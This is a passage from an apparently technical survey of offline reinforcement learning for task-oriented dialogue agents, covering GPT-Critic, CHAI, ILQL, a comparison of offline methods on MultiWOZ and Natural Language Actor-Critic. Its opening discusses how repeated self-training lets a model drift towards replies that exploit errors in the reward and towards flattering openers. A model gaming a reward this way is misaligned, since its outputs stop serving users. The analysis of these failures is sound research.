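|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 0% | 4% | 96% |

After two rounds, B is more common than it was with any KL penalty. In later rounds, selection favors sentences that exploit the error in the reward, as the policy gradient eventually does too. The model wrote all the sentences it is trained to imitate in these rounds.

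Real training would not follow these numbers closely. A new critic might rank the replies differently, and a model that learns a corpus imperfectly may lose its rarest sentences, as the students did in seeded iterated learning. The calculation also covers only three rounds. Still, it shows that selection slows drift but does not rule it out. Starting each round from the original pretrained model doesn't help much, because the revised corpus carries the changes forward. OpenAI suspects that its goblins spread in a similar way, through model-written examples.

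If the highest-rated candidates tend to open with "Great choice!" or recite every phone number, each round of selection can also strengthen these already common habits.

#### Replies that the model never samples

Whether a good reply ever appears among the candidates depends on how rare it is. MultiWOZ has 8,438 training conversations. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening by asking for area, price, dates and parking together, sampling five candidates for each opening would produce that question in about 42 conversations. A critic that scores it highly could add it to the corpus each time, and later rounds could build on those examples.

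If the question had a probability of one in a billion, it would almost certainly not appear in any of the 42,190 samples, so no critic could select it. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) addresses this by using a language model to rewrite recorded conversations with better strategies than the people in them used. The agent is then trained with offline RL on both the original and rewritten conversations. The targets are still sentences from a language model, but that model has seen how the original conversation turned out.

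#### The user's next message

A more specific problem with *GPT-Critic* is that it changes the assistant's reply but keeps the user's original answer, as the standard MultiWOZ test does. If "Do you need parking?" replaces "Which part of town?", the user still answers, "The north, please."

These mismatches affect what the critic can learn. A reply that supplies a forgotten phone number gets full credit because the checker finds the number in the assistant's own words. But a question is useful for the answer it gets, and the recorded answer does not change. The four-part question would seem no better than a question about area alone, since the user in the recording still mentions only the area. The method is therefore well suited to correcting omissions but not to finding a better order of questions.

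The mismatch also limits the theorem, which applies to conversations in which users respond to what the assistant says. In later rounds, the critic learns from conversations in which users sometimes respond to something else. The standard test would not reveal the problem, because it contains the same kind of mismatch. The ConvLab result suggests that the mismatches did not cancel the method's gains. A simulated user could write new answers to the revised replies, but the method would then inherit the simulator's biases.

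### Choosing while the assistant speaks

*GPT-Critic* uses its critic only during training. A developer can instead use the critic to influence replies while the assistant talks to users, without having to change the language model's parameters.

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, combined language models with offline RL on recorded human conversations. Their critic judges whole utterances, which keeps the chain of decisions short, and they trained it with conservative Q-learning. This method adds a term to the critic's training loss:

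$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{LM}}}\big[Q(h,a)\big] - Q(h, a_{\text{data}})\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model and $a_{\text{data}}$ is the recorded reply. Minimising the term lowers the estimates for replies that the language model proposes and raises the estimate for the one a person gave. A proposed reply then gets a higher estimate than the recorded one only if the rewards strongly support it. Verma and colleagues report that their agents were realistic and better at reaching their goals. The disadvantage is the extra computation, since the language model has to generate alternative replies throughout the critic's training.

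Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) avoids writing alternatives. It needs an estimate of how well the conversation could go from a given point, and instead of searching for the best possible reply, it looks for a value near the top of what the recorded ones achieved. This value $m$ is called an expectile, and it satisfies

$$\tau\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Q - m,\, 0)\big] = (1-\tau)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(m - Q,\, 0)\big]$$

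where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. If 20% of the recorded replies in some situation are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, then $\tau = 0.5$ gives the ordinary average, 0.2. With $\tau = 0.9$, $m$ is 0.69, and with $\tau = 0.99$ it is 0.96. The estimate approaches the value of the best recorded reply, and the critic never has to judge one that is absent from the data.

ILQL treats each token as an action. When the assistant writes, the method adjusts the language model's probabilities $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ with the critic's estimates:

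$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $V(s)$ is its estimated value and $\eta$ sets the critic's influence. Suppose the language model gives "parking" a probability of 0.50 and "breakfast" 0.30 after "Do you need". If the critic's estimate is 0.1 above $V(s)$ for "parking" and 0.1 below it for "breakfast", then setting $\eta = 10$ raises the odds of "parking" over "breakfast" from 5:3 to about 12:1.

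This adjustment protects less against the critic's errors than choosing among finished sentences does. If "seven" has a probability of only 0.0001 but the critic overrates it by 1, the adjustment multiplies its probability by about 22,000 and makes it more likely than "parking". A reply beginning "Do you need seven" would hardly ever appear among five complete replies sampled from the language model, so the same error would rarely matter.

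### A comparison of offline methods

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, compared several methods on MultiWOZ, on customer-service conversations for online shops, and on conversations about cinema tickets. They first fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2, with 82 million and 355 million parameters, on the human conversations. The fine-tuned models then wrote replies for each context, and these replies became the data for offline RL.

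The reward was 1 if a reply was close enough in meaning to what the human agent had said, and 0 otherwise. "The flight from New York to Boston has been confirmed" and "Your JFK to BOS flight has been booked" share few words, but both tell the customer that the flight is booked. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations, measured the similarity, with a threshold of 0.6.

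They tested three offline methods:

- **Imitating the top replies:** The model continues its fine-tuning only on replies whose reward exceeds a threshold.
- **A Decision Transformer:** Every reply carries a label for its reward during training. In use, the model receives the label for the highest reward and writes a reply to match.
- **ILQL:** A critic learns the value of each token. It worked better for ranking complete replies from the fine-tuned model than for writing them, so the comparison uses it as a ranker.

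Imitating the top replies raises the probability of good sentences but does not push directly against bad ones, because training discards them. The Decision Transformer sees both kinds. For a reward of 0 or 1, however, the two methods have the same ideal result. If $\pi_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned model, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid h, r=1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{FT}}(y \mid h)\; p(r=1 \mid h,y)}{p(r=1 \mid h)}$$

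which keeps the successful replies in their original proportions. This is also the closest successful policy in Shenfeld and colleagues' analysis. Any advantage of the Decision Transformer would have to come from learning something useful from the failures along the way.

On average, the offline methods raised the reward by 1.5% on the cinema conversations and by 5% on the other two collections. METEOR, another measure of overlap with the human reply, rose by 2% to 3%, although it was not part of the reward. Sodhi and colleagues also report that perplexity did not get worse and that training was stable.

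These results show that learning from selected replies can improve a model without making its English worse. They are weaker evidence about conversations with a goal, because the model was rewarded for resembling the human agent. If the clerk asked about breakfast, a better question about parking would probably get no reward. This reward also favours natural language by design, so the experiment did not test what happens when reward and naturalness conflict.

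#### When a critic is worth the trouble

Sodhi and colleagues suggest a reason why simple filtering might do as well as a critic. A critic is most useful for stitching, which means joining the good beginning of one recording to the good ending of another that passes through the same state. In text, the state includes every earlier word, so once two sequences differ, they never reach the same state again and can't be stitched together.

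That argument fits a single reply better than a whole conversation. Two users may tell the assistant in different words that they want something cheap in the north. A critic that treats the two conversations as similar can combine their outcomes.

Filtering whole conversations also wastes more data as they grow longer. If clerks make the best choice half the time at each of six turns, only one conversation in 64 has the best choice at every turn. A method that imitates only perfect conversations would discard the other 63, including many excellent replies. A method with a good critic could learn from those replies. So could one with a reliable reward for each turn, which may be why CASPI did so well.

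### A critic that explains its judgements

All the critics described so far produce a number. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a number suits a language model poorly because it combines many faults into one value and gives little guidance on how to correct them. A score of 0.3 for "Would you like breakfast?" could mean that the question is irrelevant, that the user has already answered it, or that it should have come later. They also say, based partly on Sodhi and colleagues' study, that earlier critics for language models had not convincingly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning.

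Their second complaint is about the search for better replies. Nobody can score every possible reply, and in their experiments, sampling a manageable number and favouring the best did not explore enough. *GPT-Critic* has the same problem with its five candidates.

Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC) uses one language model in several roles, with a different prompt for each:

1. The policy writes a reply.
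2. A successor model writes several short descriptions of how the conversation might continue after that reply and what reward it would earn.
3. An evaluator reads the descriptions and writes a critique, which says whether the reply was the best choice and why.
4. A refinement policy reads the critique and writes an improved reply.
5. Training moves the original policy towards the refinement policy, so that it learns to give such replies without the critique.

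In the hotel example, the policy might ask about breakfast. The descriptions might predict that the user ignores the question, asks for parking and completes the booking only at the sixth turn. The critique could then be that the assistant still lacks the area, price and dates, and should ask for everything at once. A language model that would ask the four-part question once in a thousand attempts may write it readily after reading that advice, and the reply is still one the model produced itself.

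The successor model learns in much the same way as a numerical critic. Its target for a reply combines what happened at the next step with its own description of everything after that:

$$d_t = B\big(r_t,\, s_{t+1},\, a_{t+1},\, d_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the next state, $a_{t+1}$ is the policy's next reply, $d_{t+1}$ is a description of the later conversation, and $B$ merges them into one text, with more emphasis on the immediate future, as a discount would give. Because each target needs only one recorded step, NLAC can learn from old conversations as well as new ones. An earlier method whose critic wrote text had to put many complete attempts by the current policy into a single prompt, and researchers had tested it mostly on simple tasks such as navigating a grid.

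Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a function that preserves the order of replies can recover the numerical value $Q^\pi$ from the written critique. The critique then ranks replies exactly as a perfect numerical critic would, so the theorem doesn't show that words rank replies better than numbers. Any advantage of words has to come from the advice in the critique, or from text being easier for a language model to learn.

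NLAC substantially outperformed earlier training methods in tests on reasoning, web browsing and using software tools while talking with a user, and one round of refinement was enough. These results are encouraging for dialogue, where good replies can be rare and a final score gives little information about what went wrong, but they are less informative about naturalness.

A written critique can still overestimate a reply. NLAC avoids picking a reply from many candidates because its score is highest by chance, but its successor model learns partly from its own predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that users will enjoy a long list of hotels, that error can carry over from one description to the next, and the critique will recommend the list with a plausible explanation. The refinement policy also has to interpret the critique correctly and abandon its first plan, which language models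 do not always do.

NLAC's objective also doesn't keep the refined replies close to human text. *GPT-Critic* takes its candidates from a model that has just been trained to imitate a corpus of conversations, whereas NLAC's refinement policy responds to a critique that doesn't have to be readable to people. If the critique is "missing area, price, dates, parking", the policy may copy that style into its question to the user. A developer could check for this by comparing replies before and after refinement, and could reject those that are hard to read before training the policy on them.
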